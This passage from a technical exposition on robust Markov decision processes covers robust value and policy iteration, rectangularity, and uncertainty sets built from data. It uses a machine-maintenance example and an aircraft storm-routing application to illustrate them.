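The fixed point v\* is the planner's best worst-case value, by the same argument as in Shapley's game. The planner guarantees at least v\*(s) by taking a maximising action in every state, and the adversary prevents the planner from getting more than v\*(s) by answering every action with the worst transition probabilities for v\*.

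For the machine, robust value iteration starting from zero gives the Working state values of 10, 16 and 21.4 in the first three rounds. Ordinary value iteration with p = 0.1 gives 10, 16.3 and 22.2. Run is the better action in the first round, when every state is still valued at zero and a breakdown carries no penalty, and Service is better in every later round.

An algorithm usually solves the inner problem only approximately. Nilim and El Ghaoui allow an error of up to δ = (1−γ)ε/(2γ) in each solution. Discounting multiplies this error by γ in the round where it occurs and again in every later round, so the errors add up to at most γδ/(1−γ) = ε/2. The planner can therefore choose the precision of the inner solutions in advance. For the machine, with ε = 1, each solution may be off by up to about 0.056.

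Because the contraction factor is unchanged, robustness shouldn't add many rounds. Iyengar checked this on random problems with 500 states, 10 actions per state and γ = 0.9. Robust value iteration took about 152 rounds and the ordinary method about 154, but each robust round took nearly twice as long as an ordinary one.

### Robust policy iteration

Robust policy iteration computes the current policy's worst-case value and then switches to any action that does better in the robust Bellman equation. Always running has worst-case values of 54.2 in the first state and 28.8 in the second. In the first state, one period of Service followed by running is worth 7 + 0.9 × 54.2, or 55.8, so the planner switches to Service there. The new policy has worst-case values of 70 and 43, and no further switch improves them.

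Once the planner's policy is fixed, only the adversary has choices left, so it faces an ordinary MDP in which it tries to minimize the total reward. Satia and Lave's loop is policy iteration on that MDP. For the policy of always running, the loop might start with p = 0, which gives values of 100 and 70. The worst probability for those values is p = 0.2, which gives new values of 54.2 and 28.8. For these values, p = 0.2 is still the worst choice.

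This also settles the question that Satia and Lave left open. Each pass after the first lowers the values at least as far as a round of value iteration would, but never below the policy's worst-case values. Each of these passes therefore reduces the error to at most γ times its previous size. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same loop and bounds the number of passes.

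The complete method is a form of Hoffman and Karp's algorithm for Markov games, since the adversary finds a full best reply to each of the planner's policies. Unlike the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method, it can't cycle, because the worst-case values of successive policies never decrease.

The running time of robust policy iteration depends largely on the evaluation step. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that the method takes polynomial time for a fixed γ if evaluation uses a linear program. This bound isn't strongly polynomial, because no strongly polynomial algorithm is known for linear programming. Asadi (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* that, given exact worst-case values for fixed policies, the rest of the method is strongly polynomial for any compact uncertainty set.

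Two kinds of set also allow a strongly polynomial evaluation. L∞ sets limit the change in each probability, and L₁ sets limit the sum of the changes. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) proved this for L∞ sets in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, and Asadi's later paper extended the result to L₁ sets. A strongly polynomial algorithm for the general model is probably a long way off. According to *Linear Programming Representations*, such an algorithm would also solve the ninth of Stephen Smale's problems for the twenty-first century, which asks for a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming.

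### Why the usual linear program fails

A planner can also solve an ordinary MDP with one linear program. It looks for the smallest values that satisfy

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

for every state and action. The robust version would be

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′).

Iyengar noted that this problem is no longer convex. The new constraint holds if v(s) is large enough for at least one p in the set. The value functions that satisfy it for a given p form a half-space, so the constraint allows a union of half-spaces, which is usually not convex.

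In the machine example, the values 70 for Working and 43 for Broken satisfy all the constraints, and so do 100 and 200, but their midpoint, 85 and 121.5, does not. At the midpoint, Broken is worth more than Working, so the worst case for Run is p = 0, and the constraint requires a Working value of at least 10 + 0.9 × 85 = 86.5.

Evaluating a fixed policy doesn't have this problem. The planner then looks for the largest values with

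v(s) ≤ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′)

for every p in U(s,a), where a is the policy's action in s. All of these inequalities have to hold together, so they cut out a convex region. That is why a linear program can do the evaluation step in policy iteration when the sets have flat sides.

Convex formulations of the whole robust problem came later and have serious drawbacks. *On the convex formulations of robust Markov decision processes* (2022) gives the first one, using a smoothed version of the problem and an exponential change of variables. The number of variables and constraints grows only linearly, but some of the coefficients are very large. For sets of transition probabilities with flat sides, Grand-Clément derives a linear program whose number of variables grows with the number of deterministic policies. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are 1,048,576 deterministic policies,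 and Grand-Clément considers the program most likely impractical.

### A game against nature

Researchers often call the imagined adversary "nature". The planner picks an action a in state s, nature sees it and picks p from U(s,a), and chance then draws the next state from p. This is a turn-based Markov game. If U(s,a) has flat sides, nature needs to consider only the set's corners, because the expected value is linear in p. For Run, the corners are p = 0 and p = 0.2. Conversely, Asadi and colleagues note that robust MDPs with L∞ sets include all turn-based stochastic games. But fast algorithms for turn-based games don't automatically carry over to robust MDPs, because the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states.

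In Shapley's game, the planner may have to randomise so that the adversary can't predict its action. In the robust game, randomising doesn't improve on a deterministic policy, because nature sees the action before it responds. A planner who randomises receives an average of the worst-case values of the individual actions, and an average can't exceed the largest of them, so always taking the best action is at least as good. Rasouli and Saghafian make the same point for robust problems in which the planner can't fully observe the state, provided that nature has perfect information about the planner's actions.

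With a rectangular set, nature doesn't actually need to see the action. Suppose both players choose simultaneously in the Working state and the future is worth 70 from Working and 43 from Broken. The planner's payoffs are then:

| | p = 0 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 73 | 68.1 |
| Service | 70 | 70 |

The right-hand column never gives the planner more than the left-hand one, so nature can choose p = 0.2 without knowing the planner's action. But in Shapley's two-state game, each column was better for the adversary against one row and worse against the other. Rectangularity rules this out because nature chooses separately for each action, so it can choose the worst response to every action in advance.

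Nilim and El Ghaoui proved the general result, which they call perfect duality:

max over π of min over P = min over P of max over π.

In any game, the planner does at least as well by seeing nature's choice first, which gives one inequality. For the other, let nature fix the probabilities p° that solve the inner problem for v\* at every state and action. The robust Bellman equation then becomes the ordinary Bellman equation for the model p°, and v\* still solves it, so even a planner who knows p° can't get more than v\*. In the machine example, if the planner knows that nature has fixed p = 0.2, the planner's best reply still earns 70.

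The order of moves therefore makes no difference in a rectangular robust MDP, unlike in Shapley's game. Nilim and El Ghaoui also showed this for a game in which the two sides take turns in every period.

### Probabilities that change and probabilities that stay fixed

Rectangularity allows nature to pick new probabilities each time the process returns to a state. In many applications, the probabilities are fixed but the planner doesn't know them. Iyengar calls the first case the dynamic model and the second the static model.

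A stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, has the same value in both models. Against such a policy, nature faces an ordinary MDP, and one of its best plans is to make the same choice on every visit to a state. Bagnell and colleagues had found that, for convex sets, the two models have the same optimal policies if the planner is limited to stationary ones. Iyengar extended this to non-convex sets and showed that every stationary policy, optimal or not, has the same value in both models.

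The dynamic model can be far too pessimistic over a few periods. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Somebody draws a ball, says after one period whether it is green, and reveals its colour after two. The probability of red is 1/3 whatever the mix of blue and green. With a rectangular set, however, nature can choose a different mix for each announcement. If any mix is possible, nature can set the probability of green to 2/3, as if the urn had no blue balls, and then set the probability of red, given that the ball isn't green, to 1/3, as if the urn had no green balls. The probability of red falls to 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so a bet that pays 90 on red has a worst-case value of 10, although it is worth 30.

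The choice of model depends partly on how quickly conditions change. In Iyengar's example of road traffic, conditions may have changed by the time a driver returns to the same junction, so independent choices are reasonable. His other example is a data network, which sends packets through the same node again so quickly that the delays are probably unchanged. The distinction matters less in discounted problems with long horizons. Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that the gap between the two models' optimal values shrinks geometrically, at rate γ, as the number of periods grows.

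If the probabilities are fixed, the planner can also learn them along the way. Iyengar writes that this is why stationary policies aren't optimal against a static adversary. Learning can't raise the guarantee, however, because duality implies that a static adversary can fix p° at the outset and hold every planner to at most v\*. Nilim and El Ghaoui likewise found the same optimal worst-case value for fixed and changing probabilities when the horizon is infinite. Learning can still raise the reward when the true model is better than the worst one.

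Suppose the planner runs the machine until it first breaks, then repairs it and services it for ever. This policy uses the history, because it depends on whether a breakdown has ever happened. Its value from a Working start is (10 + 38.7p) / (0.1 + 0.9p):

| True p | Run always | Service always | Run until the first breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 75.2 | 70 | 73.0 |
| 0.2 | 54.2 | 70 | 63.4 |

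The learning policy guarantees 6.6 less than always servicing, so a strict worst-case planner would reject it, even though it earns 30 more if the machine never breaks.

### The dispute over rectangularity

Iyengar submitted the paper in December 2002 and, while preparing it for publication, learned of a 2002 technical report by Nilim and El Ghaoui on an aircraft routing problem. In his revision of May 2004, he criticises that report at some length. He acknowledges that it contains a robust counterpart of the Bellman equation, but objects that it assumes convex sets and doesn't prove that the solution is the robust value function. He adds that Nilim and El Ghaoui "do not recognize the importance of Rectangularity".

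The 2003 conference paper by Nilim and El Ghaoui answers much of this criticism. It states the duality theorem without assuming convexity and refers to a longer report for the proofs. Its method assumes rectangularity, although the paper doesn't use the word. The recursion keeps only the set of possible values for each row of the transition matrix, which lets nature choose every row independently. In the time-varying model, nature's choices in different periods are also independent. Iyengar was right that the equation needs this assumption and explained more clearly what it means and where it is unrealistic.

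Shapiro and Iyengar both credit the concept to the economists Epstein and Schneider, who used it to keep a decision-maker's plans consistent over time. In Shapiro's account, Iyengar then used it for robust MDPs, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui "in an implicit form".

Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with being the first to build uncertainty sets from statistical confidence regions and solve the resulting problems efficiently. Both journal articles appeared in 2005, Iyengar's in *Mathematics of Operations Research* and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* in *Operations Research*. Nilim and El Ghaoui report a path-planning example in which the robust strategy gave a much better worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary one, even when the planner had only a crude guess at the level of uncertainty.

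## Uncertainty sets built from data, and what they cost to solve

Robust value iteration needs an uncertainty set for every state and action. In the machine example, this set was an interval from 0 to 0.2 for the breakdown probability p, but the 0.2 was given without justification. In practice, planners derive such limits from records of past transitions, and a longer record justifies a smaller set. The shape of the set determines how hard the inner problem is to solve and which outcomes the adversary can cause.

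### From counts to a confidence region

Suppose the planner took action a in state s in n recorded periods. The nominal probability q(s′) is the share of those periods that led to next state s′. These probabilities are the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning that no others would have made the record more likely. A natural uncertainty set contains q and every other distribution p that fits the record almost as well.

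Iyengar measures how far p is from q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s′) log( p(s′) / q(s′) ),

with natural logarithms. It is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise. If p is the true distribution and n is large, 2n·D(p‖q) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with |S|−1 degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of |S|−1 squared standard normal variables. Let c be the 95% quantile of that distribution. The set of all p with

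D(p‖q) ≤ t, where t = c/(2n),

then contains the true probabilities in about 95% of long records.

Running the machine has two possible outcomes, so there is one degree of freedom and c is 3.84. With q = 0.1 for a breakdown, the divergence of p = 0.2 is 0.2 log 2 + 0.8 log(8/9), or about 0.044. A radius of 0.044 corresponds to n = 3.84/0.089, or about 43 periods. The interval's upper end of 0.2 is therefore what a planner would get from 43 periods of running with a 10% breakdown rate. If the rate stays the same as the record grows, the upper end falls as follows:

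| Periods of running | Radius t | Highest p in the set | Guaranteed value of always running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.0447 | 0.200 | 54.2 |
| 100 | 0.0192 | 0.164 | 61.5 |
| 400 | 0.0048 | 0.131 | 68.4 |
| 670 | 0.0029 | 0.123 | 70.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.0019 | 0.119 | 71.0 |

Servicing guarantees 70, so the robust planner services the machine until the record reaches about 670 periods. But servicing provides no information about breakdowns, so a planner who adopts the robust policy after 43 periods will never have 670 periods of data unless someone runs this machine, or a similar one, to collect them.

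The chi-square approximation is rough when the record contains only four or five breakdowns. Hoeffding's inequality holds for records of any length, but it gives the same margin of 0.1 with 95% confidence only after about 185 periods.

Nilim and El Ghaoui also propose a likelihood set, which contains every p under which the record's log-likelihood is at least a chosen number. This is equivalent to D(q‖p) ≤ t, with the two distributions swapped. The swap makes little difference for the machine, where the upper end after 43 periods is about 0.21 instead of 0.20. It matters much more for next states that don't appear in the record.

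### Which outcomes the adversary can reach

With two next states, every convex uncertainty set is an interval for p. To tell the sets apart, suppose that a running machine can also become Wrecked, a state that yields no further reward, and that the record contains no such transition. The nominal probabilities are then 0.9 for Working, 0.1 for Broken and 0 for Wrecked. The table gives the highest probability of Wrecked that each set allows when its radius is just large enough for the probability of Broken to reach 0.2.

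| Set | Radius | Highest probability of Wrecked |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler, D(p‖q) | 0.044 | 0 |
| Chi-square | 0.111 | 0 |
| Likelihood, D(q‖p) | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| L1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Wasserstein | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The Kullback–Leibler set allows no wrecks because p(s′)/q(s′) is infinite for a next state with q(s′) = 0 and p(s′) > 0. The same is true of the chi-square set, which contains all p with Σ (p(s′)−q(s′))²/q(s′) ≤ t. In both sets, the adversary can only reweight outcomes that have already occurred. This is a serious gap if the record is short. An accident with a 5% chance per period has an 11% chance of never occurring in 43 periods, in which case both sets treat it as impossible.

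The likelihood set handles such accidents better. If p gives the unseen states a total probability of m, then D(q‖p) is at least −log(1−m), so m can't exceed 1−e⁻ᵗ. With three next states and 95% confidence, this limit is 1−0.05^(1/n), the usual 95% upper limit for the probability of an event that hasn't occurred in n trials. For 100 periods it is about 3%.

Another remedy is to add imaginary observations. In Nilim and El Ghaoui's version, a prior distribution raises the count of each next state, so no nominal probability is zero. This works poorly when there are many states. With 1,000 possible next states and 100 real observations, one extra count per state would give the imaginary data ten times the weight of the real data.

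The L1 set limits the sum of the absolute differences between p(s′) and q(s′) to a budget κ. Half of this sum is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. The adversary can move κ/2 of probability to any state. In a large model, it usually picks the worst state in the whole model, however unlikely a direct transition there may be, unless the planner manually excludes such transitions.

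A Wasserstein set lets less probability move between states that are farther apart. The planner chooses a distance between each pair of states, and the Wasserstein distance from q to p is the smallest total of probability moved times distance needed to turn q into p. Suppose Broken is one unit from both Working and Wrecked, which are two units from each other. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary could turn every breakdown into a wreck, or it could move at most 0.05 of probability from Working to Wrecked. The result depends on the chosen distances, which don't come from the counts.

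Wasserstein sets are particularly useful when the state is continuous, because the data will then rarely contain the same state twice. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* (2018) builds them directly from data for such problems and proves a probabilistic guarantee for the policy's performance on new data, but the inner problem is then infinite-dimensional. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) describes a model by Derman and Mannor in which the Wasserstein ball contains probability distributions over transition models rather than over next states. The resulting Bellman operator is still a contraction. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDP* (2020) turns the update for Wasserstein problems into a convex program and starts each round from the previous round's solution.

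The simplest uncertainty set is a list of K scenarios, such as one model per season. The adversary can make the machine fail only if failure is possible in one of the scenarios. A rectangular set, by contrast, lets the adversary combine winter's probabilities in one state with summer's in another.

Iyengar advises against uncertainty sets that limit either the largest change in any one probability or the Euclidean distance between p and q. These sets are popular in modelling, but he argues that statistical theory provides no good way to choose their size from data.

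### Reducing the Kullback–Leibler problem to one variable

In the inner problem, the adversary chooses p from the uncertainty set to minimise Σ p(s′)v(s′), where v(s′) is the current value of next state s′. For the Kullback–Leibler set, convex duality reduces this problem from |S| unknowns to one.

Replace the limit on the divergence with a price λ > 0 for each unit of it. The adversary now minimises

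Σ p(s′) v(s′) + λ [ Σ p(s′) log( p(s′)/q(s′) ) − t ]

over all probability distributions p. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one next state to another can't help, so the derivative must be the same for every next state:

v(s′) + λ log( p(s′)/q(s′) ) + λ = constant.

Solving for p gives

p(s′) = q(s′) e^(−v(s′)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ q(u) e^(−v(u)/λ).

The adversary thus multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that falls exponentially with the value of the next state, then rescales the results to sum to one. Substituting this p into the objective cancels the terms in v and leaves −λ log Z − λt.

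For every price λ, this number is a lower bound on the worst case, because the bracket is zero or negative for any p within the limit. Convex duality guarantees that the best price makes the bound exact:

min over p of Σ p(s′)v(s′) = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λ log Σ q(s′) e^(−v(s′)/λ) − λt ].

In the machine example, under constant servicing, Working is worth 70 and Broken is worth 43 as next states, and t is 0.044. The best λ is about 33.3. The factor for Broken is then 2.25 times the factor for Working, so p(Broken) is 0.225/1.125 = 0.2. The formula gives 64.6, which equals 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 43.

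The expression in brackets is concave in λ, so bisection can find the maximum. It checks the slope at the middle of an interval, keeps the half that contains the maximum, and repeats. The first interval runs from 0 to the gap between the highest and lowest values, divided by t. Nilim and El Ghaoui bound the computation by a multiple of |S| log(v_max/δ), where v_max is an upper bound on the values and δ is the permitted error. With v_max = 100, γ = 0.9 and a final error of at most 0.1, δ is about 0.0056 and the logarithm corresponds to about 14 halvings. Each halving computes an exponential for every next state, whereas an ordinary update needs one weighted sum.

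Finding the worst case in the likelihood set also reduces to a search over one variable, μ, which can be done by bisection. The worst probabilities for the next states in the record are proportional to q(s′)/(v(s′)−μ), where μ is no higher than the lowest value of any next state. An unseen state receives probability only if it has that lowest value.

For a Wasserstein set, the planner can again penalize the adversary, this time by λ per unit of probability times distance. The adversary then moves the probability at each recorded next state s to the state u with the lowest v(u) + λ·distance(s,u). Without shortcuts, each pass compares every recorded next state with every possible destination, which takes up to |S|² comparisons instead of |S|. A list of K scenarios needs no duality, since the planner computes K averages and takes the lowest.

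### Sorting for L1 and chi-square sets

In an L1 set, the adversary does the most damage by moving probability from the best next states to the worst one. A budget of κ pays for moving κ/2, because the sum of absolute differences counts each move twice, once where the probability leaves and once where it arrives. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Sort the next states by value.
2. Add κ/2 to the probability of the lowest-valued state, or less if that would take it above 1.
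3. Remove the same amount from the other states, starting with the most valuable and emptying each one before going on to the next.

*Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) gives an example with four states, whose values are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and whose nominal probabilities are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. With κ = 0.6, the adversary shifts probability to the last state, taking all 0.2 from the first and 0.1 from the second. This lowers the average value from 2.6 to 1.8.

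Sorting takes on the order of |S| log |S| operations and the rest takes a single pass, while general-purpose linear programming can take time that grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of states. Iyengar's bound allows for a separate sort at every state and action. But if the reward doesn't depend on the next state, as in the machine example, the sorted order is the same for every state and action, so one sort per round is enough. A robust round then takes the same order of time as an ordinary one.

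The planner can also give the states different weights, so that changing a well-estimated probability uses up more of the budget. The worst state then isn't always the best target. In another example from Ho and colleagues, the values are 2.9, 0.9, 1.5 and 0, and the weights are 1, 1, 2 and 2. Moving probability from the first state to the second loses 2.0 in value and uses 2 units of budget, whereas moving it to the fourth loses 2.9 and uses 3. The adversary starts with the second state because it loses more value per unit of budget. The algorithm increases the budget from zero and tracks the worst p, in which only two probabilities change at a time.

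The chi-square set has an even simpler answer as long as no probability reaches zero. If m is the nominal average of v and σ its standard deviation, the worst case is

m − σ√t.

For the machine, m is 67.3, σ is 8.1 and t is 0.111, which again gives 64.6. If a next state is far more valuable than the average, this formula can give it a negative probability. Iyengar handles such cases by sorting the states and finding which of the most valuable ones get probability zero. He notes that Nilim and El Ghaoui's earlier method omitted the requirement that probabilities be nonnegative.

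Iyengar presents the chi-square and L1 sets as approximations to the Kullback–Leibler set, but their radii must be chosen carefully. D(p‖q) is never more than the chi-square distance, so a chi-square set with the same radius t lies inside the Kullback–Leibler set. The smaller set gives less protection, although Iyengar calls it conservative. When p is close to q, the divergence is about half the chi-square distance, so the chi-square set needs a radius of 2t for the same confidence. With a radius of t, it contains the true probabilities in about 83% of long records if there are two next states, and in only about 0.1% if there are 100.

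An L1 set with radius √(2t) contains the Kullback–Leibler set. For the machine after 43 periods, the L1 set allows a breakdown probability of almost 0.25. Iyengar gives the radius as √(2 ln 2 · t), which is correct for base-2 logarithms but too small for the natural logarithms that the chi-square calibration requires.

### The cost of a full round

An ordinary round takes |S|²|A| operations, and for Kullback–Leibler, chi-square and L1 sets, the algorithms above increase this by at most a logarithmic factor. They require the adversary to choose separately for each action. If the adversary instead has one budget for all the actions in a state, the planner may have to randomise, and the inner problem no longer splits into one problem per action.

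Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, solve this harder case with almost as little computation. Their method starts with a guess at the worst-case value, computes the smallest deviation from q that would push each action's value down to the guess, and checks whether the total fits the budget. Bisection then improves the guess. Apart from factors that depend on the required precision, a round takes on the order of |S|²|A| log |S| operations for weighted L1 sets, |S|²|A| log |A| for Kullback–Leibler sets, and |S|³|A| for weighted Euclidean sets. General-purpose interior-point methods take about |S|³|A|³ in practice, and in the experiments the specialized algorithms were several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers.

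A faster method by Derman and colleagues solves robust problems in almost the same time as ordinary ones. Ho and colleagues point out that the adversary's "probabilities" in this method may be negative or fail to sum to one, which can make the policy too cautious. The radius of the uncertainty set also has to shrink in proportion to 1/√|S|.

Planners can also save time within each round. The partial policy iteration of Ho and colleagues only approximates each policy's worst-case value, with an error limit that shrinks from one round to the next. The limit must shrink because careless approximation can make a robust method cycle forever. With the shrinking limit, the method keeps the guaranteed convergence rate of γ. In their tests, it was many orders of magnitude faster than robust value iteration with a linear programming solver.

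### How the need for data grows

The number of next states has a much larger effect on the amount of data. The chi-square quantile in Iyengar's radius has one degree of freedom fewer than there are states, so it grows almost in proportion to |S|:

| Possible next states | 95% quantile | Observations for a radius of 0.044 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.84 | 43 |
| 100 | 123 | about 1,390 |
| 1,000 | about 1,074 | about 12,100 |

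These observations are for a single state and action. A model with 1,000 states and ten actions has 10,000 such pairs, so it would need about 121 million observations, spread evenly across the pairs.

With much less data, the Kullback–Leibler set hardly restricts the adversary. If a state makes up a fraction f of the recorded next states, the adversary can send the process there with certainty once t is at least −log f. With 1,000 states and one disaster in 100 periods, t is about 5.4 and −log 0.01 is about 4.6, so the robust planner treats the disaster as inevitable. The chi-square approximation is also unreliable for so short a record, because it assumes many observations of each possible outcome.

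Some of this caution is unnecessary, because the set has to cover the true probabilities in every direction, while the planner uses only one average, Σ p(s′)v(s′). For small t, the worst case is about √(2t) standard deviations of v below the nominal average. With 100 states, this margin is 11.1/√n standard deviations, compared with 1.96/√n for an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the average of one fixed v. The planner can't simply use that interval, because v is computed from the same record, but the comparison indicates how much covering every direction widens the margin.

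The 95% confidence level also applies to each state-action pair separately, so with 10,000 pairs, about 500 of the sets would not contain the true probabilities. To have 95% confidence that all the sets contain them, the planner can raise the confidence level for each pair to 99.9995%. This increases the quantile from 3.84 to about 21 when there are two possible next states, but only from 1,074 to about 1,210 when there are 1,000.

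In *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong build one likelihood region for the whole transition matrix and then project it onto each row. This can be far more cautious than adjusting the confidence for each row separately, because the rows share a single budget before the projection but each can use all of it afterward. For a matrix with 100 states, the quantile is about 10,100 with the projection and about 152 with the separate adjustment.

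Sparse transitions greatly reduce the data needed. If only five next states can follow a given state and action, and these are known in advance, there are four degrees of freedom and the quantile is 9.49. About 107 observations then give a radius of 0.044, whether the model has 100 states or a million. The inner problem also shrinks to five probabilities.

This requires knowing in advance which transitions are possible. Taking the list from the observed data treats every outcome not yet seen as impossible. Using all |S|−1 degrees of freedom with a Kullback–Leibler set isn't a good solution either, because the radius grows to allow for unseen states, but the adversary still can't reach them. The larger radius only lets it further distort the probabilities of states already in the data.

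### Iyengar's experiments

Iyengar tested the benefit of robust planning on random stopping problems. In each period, the planner either stops and collects a reward or continues at a cost, for up to 10 or 20 periods. The problems had 100 or 200 states, with at most 40 or 80 possible next states from each. He simulated a path of 100|S|² transitions (one million for the 100-state problems), estimated the transition probabilities from it, and built Kullback–Leibler uncertainty sets around the estimates.

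At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy in the nominal model, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. The two policies differed in only a few states, which suggests that the decisions in those states caused most of the ordinary policy's exposure to the worst case.

These results come from three simulation runs, and Iyengar calls them preliminary. The ratio of 2.5 also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale, because subtracting costs can make the denominator small. More importantly, he compared the policies under the nominal model and the worst model in the set, but not under the true probabilities that generated the data, so we can't tell which policy would have earned more in practice. If the sets used the stated |S|−1 degrees of freedom, they were also wider than necessary. With 40 possible next states, the quantile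 would be about 55 instead of 123.

Iyengar also extended his timing comparison of robust and ordinary value iteration to random problems of other sizes, using chi-square sets. As at 500 states, the two methods needed almost the same number of rounds. The times per problem were:

| States | Ordinary value iteration | Robust value iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 1,000 | 33 s | 84 s |
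| 2,000 | 136 s | 650 s |

Nilim and El Ghaoui wrote in 2003 that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost", and they repeated the claim in the abstract of their 2005 article. In Iyengar's measurements, the robust problem took nearly five times as long to solve as the non-robust one at 2,000 states. The times stayed below the logarithmic bound he had predicted but were getting closer to it. Between 200 and 2,000 states, the robust time grew about 915-fold, almost with the cube of the number of states. The running time of an algorithm of order |S|² log |S| should have grown only about 143-fold.

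The code is the likely explanation, since the robust method even ran faster than the ordinary one at 200 states. Iyengar warned that both programs needed optimising before anyone could fully trust the times. The claim of almost no extra computation is fair if it refers to how the number of operations grows, but a factor of 14 in running time for bisection, or five for sorting, still matters in practice.

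### Routing aircraft around storms

Nilim and colleagues applied the likelihood set to a flight whose direct route crosses a possible storm. Storm forecasts at the time detected only 28% of storms, and 75% of their warnings were false alarms. The US aviation authority wanted at least 80% of storms detected and at most 20% of warnings to be false alarms.

In the simulation, an aircraft flies 360 nautical miles and receives a weather update every 15 minutes. In the weather record, a storm in the zone persisted until the next update in 80 of 100 cases, and a clear zone stayed clear in 75 of 100. Avoiding the zone, as was standard practice, made the flight 51.5% longer. An ordinary MDP policy heads towards the zone and turns away if necessary. This cut the expected delay to 8.02% if the policy's probabilities were exactly right.

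When the probabilities contained errors, the delay under the ordinary policy rose to at least 25.1%. The robust policy's delay was almost 10% lower, so most of the improvement over standard practice came simply from planning with probabilities. Robust planning took 8.32 seconds, compared with 3.83 seconds for ordinary planning.

Adding storms increases computation much more than adding robustness does. Each added storm doubles the number of states, as each added machine does in the workshop, whichever method the planner uses. Nilim and colleagues considered their algorithm practical for around ten storms.

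## Errors linked across states, and the price of ignoring the link, since 2006

A rectangular uncertainty set lets the adversary choose the worst transition probabilities separately at each state and action, but real errors often have a common cause. If a robot is heavier than its designers assumed, all its movements change, and bad weather affects every leg of a flight. The adversary's separate choices can produce combinations of errors that no single cause could. Xu and Mannor wrote about the tradeoff between robustness and performance in 2006, and later researchers have looked for uncertainty sets that account for these links without making the problem too hard to solve.

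### One cause with opposite effects

Suppose the weather affects both breakdowns and repairs. In warm weather, a running machine breaks with probability 0.1 and every repair succeeds, as before. In cold weather, it breaks with probability 0.05, but 40% of repairs fail, and the planner has to pay another 20 to try again. The weather never changes, but the planner doesn't know whether it is warm or cold.

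| | Breakdown probability | Repair succeeds | Value of always running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.1 | 1 | 75.2 |
| Cold | 0.05 | 0.6 | 80.3 |
| Rectangular worst case | 0.1 | 0.6 | 63.0 |

Running the machine beats servicing it, which is worth 70, in both kinds of weather. The smallest rectangular set that contains both cases also contains the third row, which combines warm-weather breakdowns with cold-weather repairs and can't occur. A planner who uses this set services the machine, which protects only against that impossible combination and gives up 5.2 if the weather is warm and 10.3 if it is cold.

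The right choice depends on the assumption that the weather never changes. If a cold spell could follow every breakdown, the third row would be possible and servicing would be the right choice.

### Links within one state

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) uses a statistical confidence region as the uncertainty set, as Nilim and El Ghaoui did, so the robust policy earns at least its worst-case value with the chosen confidence. The paper also shows how to plan with state-wise rectangular, or s-rectangular, uncertainty sets, in which the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state can depend on one another but its choices in different states are independent.

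For example, suppose the planner can run the machine with oil A or oil B. The machine breaks with probability p with oil A and 0.2−p with oil B, where p is unknown but lies between 0 and 0.2. A rectangular set would let the adversary make both oils break the machine with probability 0.2, so running would be worth 54.2 and the planner would choose servicing. With the link, always using oil A still guarantees only 54.2, because p could be 0.2. But if the planner tosses a coin in each period to choose the oil, the machine breaks with probability 0.1 whatever p is, and running is worth 75.2. No policy can guarantee more, because when p = 0.1 the two oils are equally good and 75.2 is the most any policy can earn.

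The planner's best policy may therefore have to randomise, possibly with irrational probabilities, as in Shapley's game. The adversary knows the planner's probabilities but has to fix the transitions for all actions in the state before the planner draws one. The Bellman equation becomes

v\*(s) = max over π(·|s) of min over P in U(s) of Σ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v\*(s′) ],

where U(s) contains the joint choices for all actions in state s. The adversary of a fixed policy again faces an MDP, in which each move sets the transitions for a whole state. The update is still a contraction with factor γ, so value iteration works as before. Grand-Clément points out a practical drawback of randomising in healthcare, where a doctor would have to explain why a treatment depended on a random number.

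In the state-wise model, the set must also be convex for a policy based only on the current state to be optimal, whereas rectangular sets don't have to be. Suppose p is fixed and can only be 0 or 0.2, so that one oil never causes a breakdown. The planner can then start with a random oil and switch permanently after the first breakdown. This is worth 100 if the first oil is the good one and 80.7 otherwise, for an average of 90.4. A planner who ignores the past can't guarantee more than 75.2. Allowing p = 0.1 as well lowers the best guarantee to 75.2, because a breakdown may then not show which oil is better. Grand-Clément gives a similar example with two candidate models, in which remembering the first outcome beats every policy that depends only on the current state.

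### Why general sets are hard

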